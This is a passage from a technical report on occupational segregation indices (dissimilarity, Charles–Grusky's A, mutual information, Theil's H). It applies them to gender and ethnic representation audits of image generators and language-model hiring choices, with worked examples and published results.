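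Elbers accepts, however, that the margins can distort comparisons over time. The decline of factory work removed many jobs held almost entirely by men, which lowers most indices even if the remaining factories are as segregated as before. Alonso-Villar and del Río (2024), in *From the Extent of Segregation to Its Consequences in Terms of Wellbeing*, report that researchers still disagree on whether to use margin-free measures.

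### Odds ratios and the index A

In the example, nursing has nine women for every man, and software has one woman for every four men, a ratio of 0.25. Dividing 9 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 36. If half the women in each occupation leave, the two ratios fall to 4.5 and 0.125, but the odds ratio is still 36. It also stays the same if either occupation grows without changing its ratio of women to men.

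Charles and Grusky concluded that a measure can be free of both margins only if it is built from odds ratios. Their index A summarises the ratios for any number of occupations. With rⱼ for the number of women per man in occupation j, and J for the number of occupations, it is

A = exp √( (1/J) Σ (ln rⱼ − m)² )

where m is the average of ln rⱼ over the occupations. The expression under the exponential is the standard deviation of the logarithms. In the example, the logarithms are −1.39 for software, 2.20 for nursing and 0 for clerical work. Their average is 0.27 and their standard deviation is 1.48, so A is about 4.4. Roughly speaking, women or men are overrepresented by a factor of 4.4 in a typical occupation. A is 1 when every occupation has the same mix, and it has no upper limit.

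The formula also gives a value for each occupation, which is the logarithm of its ratio of women to men minus the average logarithm across occupations. The value for software is −1.66, so its ratio of women to men is about a fifth of the geometric average. Calculating this value requires data on all the other occupations.

Grusky and Charles calculated D and A for ten countries using 1990–1993 data on 64 occupations. They also split A into separate indices for segregation between and within major occupational groups. The choice of index matters, as the results for five of the countries show.

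| Country | D | A | A between major groups | A within major groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 56.5 | 6.28 | 3.41 | 4.30 |
| Japan | 44.8 | 5.87 | 2.13 | 5.12 |
| Sweden | 60.2 | 5.47 | 3.18 | 3.77 |
| United States | 45.1 | 4.39 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Italy | 43.0 | 3.31 | 1.76 | 2.92 |

Japan and the United States have almost the same D, but Japan's A is much higher. Most of the Japanese segregation lies within the major groups, so a study that used only broad categories would miss it. Sweden has the highest D of the ten countries but only the sixth-highest A.

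Even A can hide large differences between countries in which occupations are mostly female or male. Grusky and Charles used data from ten countries to test a model in which all countries share one pattern of segregation and differ only in its strength, which is what a single index assumes. The model explained 14% of the variation between countries, compared with 33% in their earlier test with six broad occupations in eight countries. They therefore recommend comparing the values for individual occupations and treating A as a supplement.

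### Watts's objections

Watts (1998), in *Occupational gender segregation*, compared A with D and with the Karmel–Maclachlan index. One objection to A is that it can change when statisticians merge or split occupations that have the same mix. Suppose they split the clerical workers in the example into two occupations, each with 25 women and 25 men. A falls from 4.4 to 3.6, although nobody has changed jobs, while D stays at 0.49. A changes because it gives every occupation equal weight, and the gender-balanced clerical work now counts twice.

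Grusky and Charles concede that A has this property. They consider it a smaller problem for occupations than for schools, because people recognise occupations as real divisions of work. But they admit that scholars constantly disagree about where the divisions lie. That disagreement probably matters for software work, because the boundaries between American developers, programmers and testers are loose.

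Grusky and Charles also reply that their model, which assumes one shared pattern of segregation, passes the test whenever it fits the data, because merging identical occupations does not change its estimate of segregation's strength. This is correct, but the model fitted their own ten countries poorly, so the defence applies to few real comparisons.

Watts also objected that the method suits only broad categories, which can conceal much of the segregation. Charles and Grusky's earlier work partly supports this concern. When they merged 45 occupations into six, 47% of the association between sex and occupation disappeared in the American data and 67% in the Japanese data. The later analysis of 64 occupations, done partly in answer to Watts, showed that the method can handle more detail.

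In the rejoinder *The analysis of sex segregation*, Watts (1998) denied that only odds ratios can give margin-free results and called A "beset with problems of interpretation". Watts also argued that fitting Charles and Grusky's models cannot show whether an odds ratio measures segregation better than a linear index does. That seems right, because a good fit shows only that the countries share a pattern, not that occupations should have equal weight.

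Both sides of the exchange wanted comparisons that exclude the effect of the margins. They also agreed that a single number for each year is not enough, because individual occupations can follow different trends.

### Occupations with no women

A is undefined if any occupation has no women, because zero has no logarithm. It is also undefined if any occupation has no men, because the ratio would have a zero denominator. This matters for image audits, in which some models produce no images of women programmers.

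A also changes sharply when the number of women or men in an occupation is close to zero. If software in the example had two women and 98 men, A would be 12.4. Replacing one of those women with a man would raise A to 16.9, while D would rise only from 0.61 to 0.62. *Capturing Gender-based Microsegregation* (2005) identifies both problems as limitations of indices based on log ratios and proposes a modified index.

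A simple remedy for zero counts is to add a small number to every count, but the result then depends on that number. Suppose the table has no women and 100 men in software. Adding 0.5 to every count gives an A of 23, and adding 0.1 gives 48.

Grusky and Charles suggest asking why the zero occurred. If an occupation does not exist in one country, the analyst can leave that entry out of the model. If a survey happened to reach no women in a small occupation, the analyst can use a model that assumes similar values in adjacent years or related occupations. The second method requires counts from those other years or occupations.

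Nanni (2022), in *Essays on the Sociological Analysis of Segregation and Natural Language*, proposes passing the logarithm of each odds ratio through an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so an infinite logarithm becomes −1 or 1. With one of Nanni's example curves, an odds ratio of 4 becomes about 0.83, and the ratio of 36 between nursing and software becomes 0.9997. The curve removes the undefined value but gives strong and complete segregation almost the same score.

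Nanni also built a margin-free index, Q*, that splits exactly into segregation between groups of occupations and segregation within them. Nanni describes it in the dissertation as the first margin-free index with this property.

### The mutual information index

The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil introduced a different kind of measure to the social sciences in the 1960s and 1970s. The mutual information index, M, starts with a score for each occupation:

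Lⱼ = Σ p(g|j) ln[p(g|j) / p(g)]

Here p(g|j) is group g's share of occupation j, p(g) is its share of the whole workforce, and Σ sums over the groups. Elbers calls Lⱼ a local segregation score. M is the average of these scores, weighted by occupation size.

In the three-occupation example, women are 53.3% of the workforce. The scores are 0.235 for software, 0.317 for nursing and 0.002 for clerical work. Each occupation has a third of the workers, so M is the mean of the three scores, 0.185. Software accounts for about 42% of M and nursing for nearly all the rest.

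Women are about 19% of software engineers and 47% of all workers in the United States. The score for software engineering is then

0.19 × ln(0.19/0.47) + 0.81 × ln(0.81/0.53) = 0.17

The term for women is negative because they are underrepresented, but the sum cannot be below zero. The score would be zero if women were 47% of the occupation, and about 0.63 if there were none. With two women in every 100 workers it would be 0.54, so M does not jump as women's share nears zero. The calculation treats 0 × ln 0 as zero, the value that the product approaches as the share shrinks.

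An occupation with about 76% women would also score 0.17, so the score does not show which group is underrepresented. The score also depends on the base of the logarithm, and base 2, which some researchers use, would give 0.25.

Lⱼ uses the whole workforce as its reference distribution, so the score of 0.17 measures how far the gender mix in software engineering differs from that of the workforce. A set of images with 19% women would also score 0.17, even though it would match the occupation exactly. A set with 47% women, the workforce share, would score zero.

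Lⱼ can also rise when women's share of an occupation rises. Elbers gives the example of American carpenters, compared here with all production and craft workers. In 1990, women were 1.8% of carpenters and 7.8% of the larger group, for a score of 0.036. By 2016, women were 11.1% of the larger group. If the number of women had grown by the same proportion in every occupation, and the number of men had also fallen by a uniform proportion, women would have been 2.6% of carpenters. The score would have risen to 0.051 because the gap in percentage points would have widened.

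Software developers contribute little to the American total because they make up only about 1.4% of workers. Women were 20.3% of developers in 2025, which gives the occupation a score of about 0.15. Multiplied by developers' share of the workforce, this is roughly 1% of the national M that Elbers's figures for 2016 imply.

### Theil's H and several ethnic groups

The largest possible value of M depends on the sizes of the groups. Elbers compares two imaginary labour markets in which no occupation has both women and men. One has 100 women and 100 men, and M is 0.69. The other has 20 women and 180 men, and M is only 0.33. To put both on the same scale, Theil's H divides M by the entropy of the workforce:

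H = M / E, where E = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

Theil's index H is the mutual information index M divided by the workforce's entropy, which measures how evenly workers are split between the groups. H is 1 in both hypothetical markets because each is completely segregated. Elbers still sees a case for M, because an all-male occupation is less surprising when 90% of workers are men.

H is easier to read than M, but it is not margin-free. The table shows how four measures respond to changes in the three-occupation example.

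| Change to the example | D | A | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 4.4 | 0.185 | 0.267 |
| Half the women leave every occupation | 0.49 | 4.4 | 0.177 | 0.270 |
| Clerical work grows tenfold | 0.13 | 4.4 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Clerical work splits into two identical halves | 0.49 | 3.6 | 0.185 | 0.267 |

The last two rows show that each side of the dispute gives up one kind of invariance. A stays the same when clerical work grows but changes when clerical work is relabelled, whereas the other three do the reverse.

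D and A compare two groups at a time, but M and H can compare any number because their formulas add one term per group. Suppose a workforce is 60% White, 10% Asian and 30% from other groups, and an occupation is 50% White, 35% Asian and 15% from other groups. The three terms of Lⱼ are −0.09, 0.44 and −0.10, and the score is about 0.24. The categories must not overlap, so the published American percentages for race and Hispanic origin would need further processing.

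Scores for ethnicity are hard to compare with scores for sex. An all-White occupation in this workforce would score 0.51 and an all-Asian one 2.30, because Asian workers are a much smaller group. Dividing by the entropy does not remove this difference between occupations.

Elbers used H to measure residential segregation among four ethnic groups in Brooklyn and found that it fell from 0.437 in 2000 to 0.398 in 2010. H covers all four groups in one number, whereas D would need six pairwise comparisons. But that number does not show which groups moved closer together.

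Small samples inflate H and M as well as D. Elbers cites calculations for a city with no segregation and ten households per block. The expected D ranges from 0.25 to 0.39, depending on the sizes of the two groups, and the expected H from 0.08 to 0.18. H's advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because H also tends to be lower than D when segregation is real. Nanni's simulations confirm that both indices are unreliable in small samples.

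### Separating the margins from the structure

Elbers uses an index that depends on the margins, then calculates how much changes in the margins contributed to a change in the index. The method builds on a proposal by Karmel and Maclachlan and uses iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts one table to match the row and column totals of another.

Elbers's example has three occupations in two years. The procedure scales the two columns of the first year's table to match the second year's totals for women and men. It then scales the rows to match the second year's occupation sizes. This changes the column totals slightly, so the procedure repeats both steps until all the totals match. Scaling a whole row or column never changes an odds ratio, so the adjusted table keeps the first year's link between sex and occupation.

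| | First year | First year, with the second year's totals | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation 1, women and men | 20 and 100 | 13.7 and 166 | 10 and 170 |
| Occupation 2, women and men | 180 and 50 | 83.5 and 56.5 | 80 and 60 |
| Occupation 3, women and men | 600 and 50 | 233 and 47.3 | 240 and 40 |
| M | 0.150 | 0.238 | 0.273 |

M rose by 0.123. Changes in the margins (occupation sizes and women's share of the workforce) would alone have raised it by 0.088, and Elbers calls the other 0.035 structural change. Working backwards from the second year gives 0.097 and 0.026 instead. Elbers averages the two versions and attributes about three-quarters of the increase to the margins. Almost all of that part comes from occupation sizes, although women's share of this workforce fell from 80% to 55%.

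The two versions differ because M depends on the margins. Grusky and Charles had raised this objection to Karmel and Maclachlan's decomposition, and it applies here too. Elbers's structural component is zero when the odds ratios do not change, but otherwise its size depends on the totals the analyst uses.

Elbers applied the method to American workers between 1990 and 2016. H fell from 31% to 26%, and structural change explained 62% of the decline in M. The change in women's share of the workforce explained only about 3%, and a shift towards less segregated occupations explained most of the rest. Segregation among managerial occupations increased, however, almost entirely for structural reasons.

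These percentages are calculated arithmetically and may not reflect causes. If the arrival of more women in the workforce changed which occupations were open to them, the method would count the resulting change as structural. Elbers acknowledges this and advises caution when the margins differ greatly.

Kujundzic and Pieters recently applied the same procedure to D. They first merge all occupations into two groups, according to whether women are overrepresented in them, and then give every country's table the same totals. In one example, D is 0.53 in one country and 0.21 in another. They attribute 63% of this gap to "true" segregation when they use the first country's totals and 30% when they use the second's.

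Across 39 countries, national income explained 52% of the variation in the ordinary D but only 29% to 33% of the variation in the adjusted D, depending on the totals used. Richer and poorer countries therefore differ in the ordinary D partly because they have different occupations and different numbers of women in work.

Merging the occupations makes the method simple, but the adjusted D still depends partly on their sizes. If each half of the table has half the workers, the adjusted D in the three-occupation example falls from 0.61 to 0.52 when clerical work grows tenfold. The ordinary D falls much further, while a fully margin-free measure would not change.

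### The segregation of one group

A researcher may want to know how segregated one group is, such as Asian women, without comparing it with every other group in turn. Alonso-Villar and del Río developed a set of measures for this in 2008. They compare the group's distribution across occupations with the distribution of all workers. The entropy version is

Φ = Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

where sⱼ is the share of the group that works in occupation j, and pⱼ is the share of all workers who do. This is also a form of local segregation, but it describes one group across all occupations, whereas Lⱼ describes all groups within one occupation. M is the average of the Φ scores, weighted by the size of each group.

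In the three-occupation example, Φ is 0.152 for women and 0.223 for men. Men are more unevenly distributed because more than half of them work in software and very few in nursing. D cannot show this difference because it gives a single value for both groups.

Alonso-Villar and del Río adapted D in the same way, by replacing one sex's distribution with that of the whole workforce. In the example, women's score is 0.23, which means that 23% of women would have to change occupation for women to be distributed like all workers. If women replace men while the number of jobs in each occupation stays the same, women's score changes only if their distribution across occupations changes.

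Separate scores are most useful for small groups, which have little weight in an overall index. A recent immigrant group could become much more segregated while M hardly changed. Alonso-Villar and del Río found that immigrant women in Spain were more segregated than native women or immigrant men between 2006 and 2024, although their segregation fell significantly.

### Properties of the measures

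The table compares the measures by the properties that matter for an audit of one occupation. "Women's employment" means that the number of employed women changes by the same proportion in every occupation, while the number of men stays the same.

| Measure | Changes with occupation sizes | Changes with women's employment | Number of groups | Value for one occupation | When an occupation has no women |
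|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Yes | No | Two | No | Defined |
| Size-standardised D | No | Yes | Two | No | Defined |
| Odds ratio | No | No | Two | Yes, against a chosen reference | Zero or undefined, and no finite logarithm |
| A | No | No | Two | Distance from the average log ratio | Undefined |
| M | Yes | Yes | Two or more | Yes, Lⱼ | Defined |
| H | Yes | Yes | Two or more | Yes, Lⱼ divided by the entropy | Defined |
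| Φ | Yes | Yes | One, compared with all workers | No | Defined |

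## Applying segregation indices to generated images

For a single occupation, the counts from an audit show how far the images are from a reference distribution. Across many occupations, they show whether the model sorts women and men into different jobs more sharply than the labour market does. Sociologists designed D and A to measure this sorting. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. If it drew 20% women in every job, its share of women would be close to the American figure for software engineers and very far from the figure for nurses, but it would not be sorting at all.

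### One occupation and one reference

Suppose women make up 2% of the people a model draws for one job, compared with 19% in the reference, and 33% for another job, compared with 50% in the reference. The table compares the two cases.

| Measure | 2% women against 19% | 33% women against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, percentage points | 17 | 17 |
| Total variation | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Odds ratio | 11.5 | 2.0 |
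| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The percentage-point gap is the number of pictures in every hundred that would have to show a woman instead of a man to match the reference. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the image shares and the reference shares. With two groups, it is the gap written as a fraction. D is the same formula applied to women's and men's distributions across occupations.

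The odds ratio is the factor by which the model changes the balance between women and men. In the first case, the reference has 4.3 men for every woman and the images have 49, which is 11.5 times as many. In the second, the number of men per woman rises from one to two, a factor of two. The odds ratio is the same whichever sex the auditor counts, but a ratio of shares is not. In the first case, women's share of the images is 9.5 times smaller than their share of the reference, while men's share is only 1.2 times larger.

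The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily the images can be told apart from a random draw from the reference. With q(g) for group g's share of the images and p(g) for its share of the reference, it is

Σ q(g) ln[q(g) / p(g)]

The result is the average evidence per image, on a logarithmic scale, that the images do not come from the reference distribution. In the first case, about 21 images would typically be enough to make the true share of 2% women twenty times as likely as 19%. In the second case, it would take about 51. Swapping the two distributions changes the first result from 0.14 to 0.27, and the swapped result is infinite if the images include no women.

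An odds ratio from a small audit has a wide margin of error. If a hundred images included three women instead of two, the odds ratio would fall from 11.5 to 7.6, and with one woman it would rise to 23. The gap would change by only one percentage point in either case. An auditor should therefore publish the counts along with the odds ratio, especially if a classifier labelled the images.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* instead divides the images' distance from parity by the workforce's distance from parity. Men's share is 48 points above parity in the first set of images and 31 points above it in the reference, which gives a ratio of 1.55, or an amplification of 55%. In the second case, the formula would divide by zero. It also gives very large values for jobs that are nearly balanced, so it suits only occupations with a clear majority of one sex.

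The local segregation score Lⱼ is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it is measured from the gender composition of the whole workforce, which is 47% women. Lⱼ is 0.54 for the images, which show 2% women, and 0.17 for the actual occupation, which has 19%. By this measure, the images make the gender composition of software engineering look about three times as unusual as it is. *The Divergence Index* (2015) builds a general measure of segregation on such deviations from the overall composition.

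The distance between the images and the occupation is 0.14, even though the two scores differ by 0.37. An auditor who wants to know whether the images match software engineers should therefore compare the images with the occupation directly.

### Several ethnic groups

Total variation extends to any number of non-overlapping groups. Suppose the reference is 50% White, 35% Asian and 15% from other groups, and two models produce the following images.

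| | White, % | Asian, % | Other groups, % | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50 | 35 | 15 | | |
| Model 1 | 80 | 12 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In both sets, 30% of the pictures would have to show someone from another group to match the reference distribution. The divergence is twice as large for Model 2 because it draws the smallest group three times as often as it should. Neither number shows which group is underrepresented, so an auditor should also publish each group's share.

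The result also depends on the categories, because merging groups can hide a difference between the images and the reference, though it can't create one. If the auditor merged Asian people with the other non-White groups, Model 2 would match the reference exactly, with 50% White and 50% non-White figures.

Divergences for sex and ethnicity are hard to compare because their maximum depends on the number of groups. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), which rewrites prompts to make the images more balanced, measures the divergence from an equal share for every group. The maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of groups, or 0.69 for two sexes and 1.95 for seven ethnic groups. A score of 0.6 would mean that nearly all the people shown were of one sex, but that the seven ethnic groups were only moderately imbalanced.

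### Groups that combine sex and ethnicity

Images can match a reference on sex and on skin tone separately but not on the combination. Suppose light-skinned women, light-skinned men, dark-skinned women and dark-skinned men each make up 25% of the reference, but make up 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the figures in a model's images. Half the figures are women and half have dark skin, as in the reference, but dark-skinned women appear less than half as often as they do in the reference.

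Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapt a metric from image search that can detect this. The auditor chooses a set of functions, each of which assigns a number to every figure. The metric, MPR, is the largest difference between a function's average over the images and its average over the reference:

MPR = max |average of c over the images − average of c over the reference|

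where the maximum is over all functions c in the chosen set. If each function simply marks the members of one group with 1 and everyone else with 0, MPR is the largest percentage-point gap for any group. In the example, it would be zero for a list with only "women" and "dark-skinned people", and 15 points for a list of the four combinations.

Jung and colleagues also use decision trees, which sort figures by a series of yes-or-no attributes and assign each one +1 or −1. They prove that MPR is then twice the largest total variation for any combination of attributes that the trees can use. In the example, a tree with one attribute shows no difference between the images and the reference. A tree with two attributes can group light-skinned women with dark-skinned men. Together they make up 80% of the images and 50% of the reference, which gives a total variation of 0.30 and an MPR of 0.60.

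More detailed trees need more images. Jung and colleagues point out that 27 attributes can produce over 7 billion combinations, so measuring all of them would take about as many images as there are people. They suggest using simpler functions when there are many attributes. They also prove an upper bound on the error, which shrinks with more images and grows with the complexity of the functions.

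Chance alone can produce a large total variation when the groups are small. If a model exactly matched a reference split evenly among 14 groups (seven ethnic groups by two sexes), the average total variation in an audit of 100 images would still be about 0.14. With 20 images, it would be about 0.33. For women and men alone, the averages would be 0.04 and 0.09.

The auditor chooses the reference for the metric. Jung and colleagues mention face datasets balanced by race, sex and age, as well as census and labour statistics. They also allow the reference to depend on the prompt, so that the absence of women would not count as an error when the prompt asks for a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete.

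### Sorting across many occupations

Auditors usually make the same number of images for every occupation, so D for those images is the size-standardised index. To compare it with the labour market, an auditor should calculate D from official statistics for the same occupations, giving each one 100 workers and keeping women's official share. The national D of 46.8 on the 100-point scale would be the wrong comparison, because it reflects the actual sizes of about 300 occupations.

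The size-standardised index gives every occupation the same weight, but it depends on women's overall numbers, so D can change when a model over-represents one sex in every occupation. We call this overall skew "tilt", to distinguish it from "sorting", the differences between occupations.

The table applies several changes to the three-occupation example while keeping 100 images in each row. "Typical odds" is the geometric mean of the number of women per man.

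| Images | Women in software, % | Women in nursing, % | Women in clerical work, % | Typical odds | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the workforce | 20 | 90 | 50 | 1.31 | 0.49 | 4.4 |
| Odds of a woman halved in every job | 11 | 82 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 4.4 |
| Odds of a woman doubled in every job | 33 | 95 | 67 | 2.62 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Sharper sorting, same typical odds | 10 | 96 | 47 | 1.31 | 0.60 | 9.1 |

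Halving the odds that an image shows a woman in every occupation raises D from 0.49 to 0.54, although the odds ratios between the occupations stay the same. An auditor who used only D could mistake this change for increased segregation. Doubling the odds instead would lower D, which could be mistaken for reduced segregation. The index A stays at 4.4 in both cases and rises only in the last row, where the odds ratios between the occupations move further from 1.

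Charles and Grusky's model separates the overall tilt toward one sex from the sorting of men and women across occupations. The average logarithm of the sex ratio measures the tilt, and each occupation's departure from that average measures the sorting. An auditor can report the change in the typical odds for the tilt and the index A for the sorting.

An auditor who prefers D can remove the tilt before calculating D. Elbers's iterative fitting can give the image table the same total number of women as the labour table, while keeping 100 images in every row. In the second and third rows, this adjustment would restore the original table and return D to 0.49.

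### Tilt and sorting in published audits

Comparing the size of each occupation's majority in the images with its real size is a quick way to distinguish a tilt towards men from sharper sorting by gender. A tilt towards men enlarges male majorities and shrinks female ones, while sharper sorting enlarges both. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) made this comparison using US workforce figures. Stable Diffusion models shrank female majorities more often than they enlarged them, while Flux models did the reverse. Both kinds of model tended to raise the overall share of men, so the Flux models seem to combine a tilt with sharper sorting.

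The published results for 13 models tested in July and August 2025 allow a rough calculation of D and A. The table treats the 25 stereotypically male professions as one occupation and the 25 stereotypically female professions as another. The American figures are unweighted averages over the professions.

| | Men in male professions, % | Men in female professions, % | Men in other professions, % | D | A |
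|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81 | 17 | 50 | 0.64 | 4.6 |
| Runway Gen-4 | 96 | 4 | 40 | 0.92 | 24 |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96 | 16 | 88 | 0.81 | 11 |
| Google Imagen 4 Fast | 88 | 24 | 60 | 0.65 | 4.8 |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64 | 38 | 44 | 0.27 | 1.7 |

Gen-4 separated women and men into different professions far more sharply than the American labour market does, even though 47% of the people it drew across all 75 professions were men. GPT Image 1 segregated them less than Gen-4 but clearly overrepresented men, who made up 88% of the people it drew in professions where about half the workers are men. Segregation in Imagen 4 Fast's images was close to that of the workforce, and in Nova Canvas's it was much lower.

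Measures that pool all the images do not detect this kind of sorting. *KG-FairDiff* therefore reports both a pooled score for the whole set of images and a score averaged over the prompts, and proves that the pooled score cannot exceed the averaged one. A model that drew only male engineers and only female nurses could have a pooled score of zero and the maximum averaged score.

A is very uncertain because each category has only about 25 images per model. Gen-4's A depends on one woman in the male professions and one man in the female ones. With two of each, A would be 11.5, while D would fall only from 0.92 to 0.84. For five of the 13 models, all 25 images of the male professions showed men, so A is undefined.

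DALL·E 3 is a much clearer case of tilt. *The Digital Mirror* found that women made up 46.8% of the figures DALL·E 3 generated for occupations where over 90% of Finnish workers are women, 8.9% where 60% to 90% are women, and 3.2% in balanced occupations. If women's actual shares in these groups are about 95%, 75% and 50%, the model reduced the odds of a figure being a woman by factors of roughly 22, 31 and 30. These factors are similar enough to suggest that DALL·E 3 kept much of the real sorting of women and men across occupations but made women far less likely to appear in all three groups.

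The changes are less even in Gupta and Brown's results for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows six occupations for which their paper gives the necessary shares.

| Occupation | Women in the workforce, % | Women in the images, % | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 22 | 2 | 13.8 |
| Firefighters | 8 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Cleaners | 46 | 20 | 3.4 |
| Nurses | 87 | 59 | 4.6 |
| Teachers | 74 | 17 | 13.9 |
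| Social workers | 82 | 22 | 16.2 |

On average, the odds of a person being a woman were about six times lower in the images than in the workforce. D is 0.39 for the images, compared with 0.56 for the workforce with equal-sized occupations, and A is 3.7 compared with 4.7. Adjusting the images to match the workforce's total of women raises D only to 0.43. The main problem in these six occupations is therefore a strong tilt towards men, while sorting is somewhat weaker than in the labour market.

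This result may not hold for all 20 occupations. Teachers and social workers have some of the largest gaps in the study, so the selection exaggerates the tilt and probably understates the sorting. (The paper gives 22% for social workers but also reports a gap that implies 20%. Using one figure or the other hardly changes D or A.) Including construction workers would make A undefined, because all 100 of their images showed men.

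### Sorting that comes from chance

Because small samples inflate D, it is above zero even for a model that chooses each figure's sex by tossing a coin. With n independent images for each of many occupations, and a probability p of drawing a woman, the expected value is approximately

√(1 / (2πn × p(1 − p)))

If each image is equally likely to show a woman or a man, this gives about 0.18 with 20 images per occupation and 0.08 with 100. *KG-FairDiff* uses ten images for each of two prompts per occupation, so a D calculated from its images would include a chance component of about 0.18. With one image per occupation, D is always 1 if both sexes appear at all. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated images, reports a single depicted gender for each of 67 occupations, of which Midjourney showed 11 as women. D would be 1 for those results too, but it would not measure how segregated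 Midjourney's images are.

An overall tilt toward men or women increases the chance component of the index. A model that drew 10% women in every occupation would score nearly 0.3 with 20 images per occupation and about 0.13 with 100. The chance component also increases when images from the same prompt are similar to each other. If 100 images per occupation carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, a model that drew women with 50% probability in every occupation would score about 0.16 instead of 0.08.

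Sociologists encounter this problem when they measure segregation in small schools, neighbourhoods and occupations. Allen, Burgess and colleagues explain in *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation* that D measures distance from an even distribution, which random allocation rarely produces. In Nanni's simulations, samples overestimated D most when the true segregation was low, the sample was small and one group was rare. In the worst case, the average overestimate was about 0.55.

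Carrington and Troske (1997), in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*, proposed measuring the distance from random allocation instead. In its usual form, the adjusted index is

(D − D*) / (1 − D*)

where D* is the average D under random allocation. With 20 images per occupation and equal numbers of women and men, a D of 0.50 becomes 0.39. Inman and Bradley (1991) derived approximations for both the mean and the variance of D under random allocation, so researchers can also check whether a value is unusually high. An auditor can get the same information by shuffling the gender labels among the images many times and recalculating D.

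The adjusted index is best read as the excess over chance. It is less suitable as an estimate of the D that unlimited images would give, because the upward error shrinks when real sorting is strong, so subtracting the full D* can overcorrect. The bootstrap instead estimates the error by resampling the data, then subtracts it. Nanni found that this reduced the error but did not remove it, and that new Bayesian methods were more accurate in small samples.

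A has the same weakness. The coin-tossing model should have an A of 1, but it would score about 1.6 with 20 images per occupation and 1.2 with 100. A logistic regression that treats the occupations as random draws from a common distribution would allow for this noise. It could also include occupations with no women, because it uses the other occupations to estimate plausible odds for them.

The simplest way to compare generated images with the labour market is to give both sides the same amount of noise. An auditor with 20 images per occupation could simulate 20 workers per occupation from the official shares, calculate D, and repeat this many times. The images are more segregated than the labour market only if their D is above most of the simulated values, after any adjustment for tilt.

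### D in hiring recommendations

Researchers have also applied D to text models. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six language models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each job, the model had to choose which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", to invite to an interview. A program matched each advertisement to the most similar occupation in the detailed US classification. The researchers then calculated D between the jobs for which a model chose the woman and those for which it chose the man.

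The researchers also adjusted the callbacks so that women got half of them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so they could do this by moving the threshold above which the woman would get the callback. The table also shows D with the threshold at each model's original callback rate.

| Model | Callbacks for women, % | D from the model's answers | D from probabilities, same callback rate | D from probabilities, half for women |
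|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Gemma | 87.3 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Granite | 61.3 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Qwen | 17.3 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3 | 73.2 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Ministral had the highest D at its original callback rate, but Gemma had the highest once the tilt was removed and women got half the callbacks. For Llama-3.1, most of the increase from 0.08 to 0.25 came from using probabilities instead of answers. A threshold turns a small difference in probability into opposite decisions, whereas the model's actual answers were noisier. The last two columns therefore show most fairly what the tilt contributed.

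Ministral favoured men mostly because of the prompt's wording. When "Ms." came before "Mr." in the prompt, its callback rate for women rose from 1.4% to 99.9%, while Llama-3.1's stayed at 41%. Chance may also have inflated Ministral's D, because so few callbacks went to women. Even if its choices had nothing to do with occupation, D could still have reached about 0.17, compared with about 0.04 for Llama-3.1.

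D still depends on the margins when the callback rate is equal. Granite's D was lowest, at 0.17, when women got 74% of the callbacks. The occupations also had different numbers of advertisements, so the results depend on which jobs employers posted on the website.

D also does not measure job quality. When half the callbacks went to women, Llama-3 and Ministral had almost the same D, at 0.32 and 0.33. But the jobs for which Llama-3 chose women paid about 16% more than those for which it chose men, while the jobs for which Ministral chose women paid about 57% less.

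## How the verdict on software-engineer images changes with the baseline

The workforce figures range from Eurostat's 12% women for Czechia to its 29% for Bulgaria, with the American figures in between. The verdict depends on which country or job code an auditor picks when the share of women in a model's images falls within this range, but not when it falls outside.

### The central study and its two scores

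Fadahunsi and colleagues adapted their 56 tasks from earlier studies of language models and DALL-E 2. Some tasks involve code, such as committing code or removing dead code, and others are ordinary office work, such as having meetings. Each prompt asked for a "photo portrait" of either "a person" or "a software engineer" doing the task, and each Stable Diffusion version produced 1,120 images for each wording, or 20 per task.

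Their gender score is the gap between the shares of male and female figures. For ethnicity, with P as a group's share of the images, they used

ethnicity bias = P(largest group) − P(smallest group)

Both scores run from 0, which counts as fair, to 1. The table adds what each score implies about the images.

| Version and wording | Gender score | Women, % (at most) | Ethnicity score | Largest ethnic group, % (at least) |
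|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2, "a person" | 0.47 | 26.5 | 0.63 | 63 |
| SD 2, "a software engineer" | 0.98 | 1 | 0.86 | 86 |
| SD XL, "a person" | 0.71 | 14.5 | 0.84 | 84 |
| SD XL, "a software engineer" | 0.96 | 2 | 0.99 | 99 |
| SD 3, "a person" | 0.59 | 20.5 | 0.56 | 56 |
| SD 3, "a software engineer" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 | 69 |

The shares of women in the table are upper limits, and the true shares would be slightly lower if a few images had no usable gender label. With 20 images that all show a man or a woman, replacing one man with a woman changes the score by 0.1, so scores such as 0.95 or 0.65 are impossible. Yet many of the published scores for single tasks have such values.

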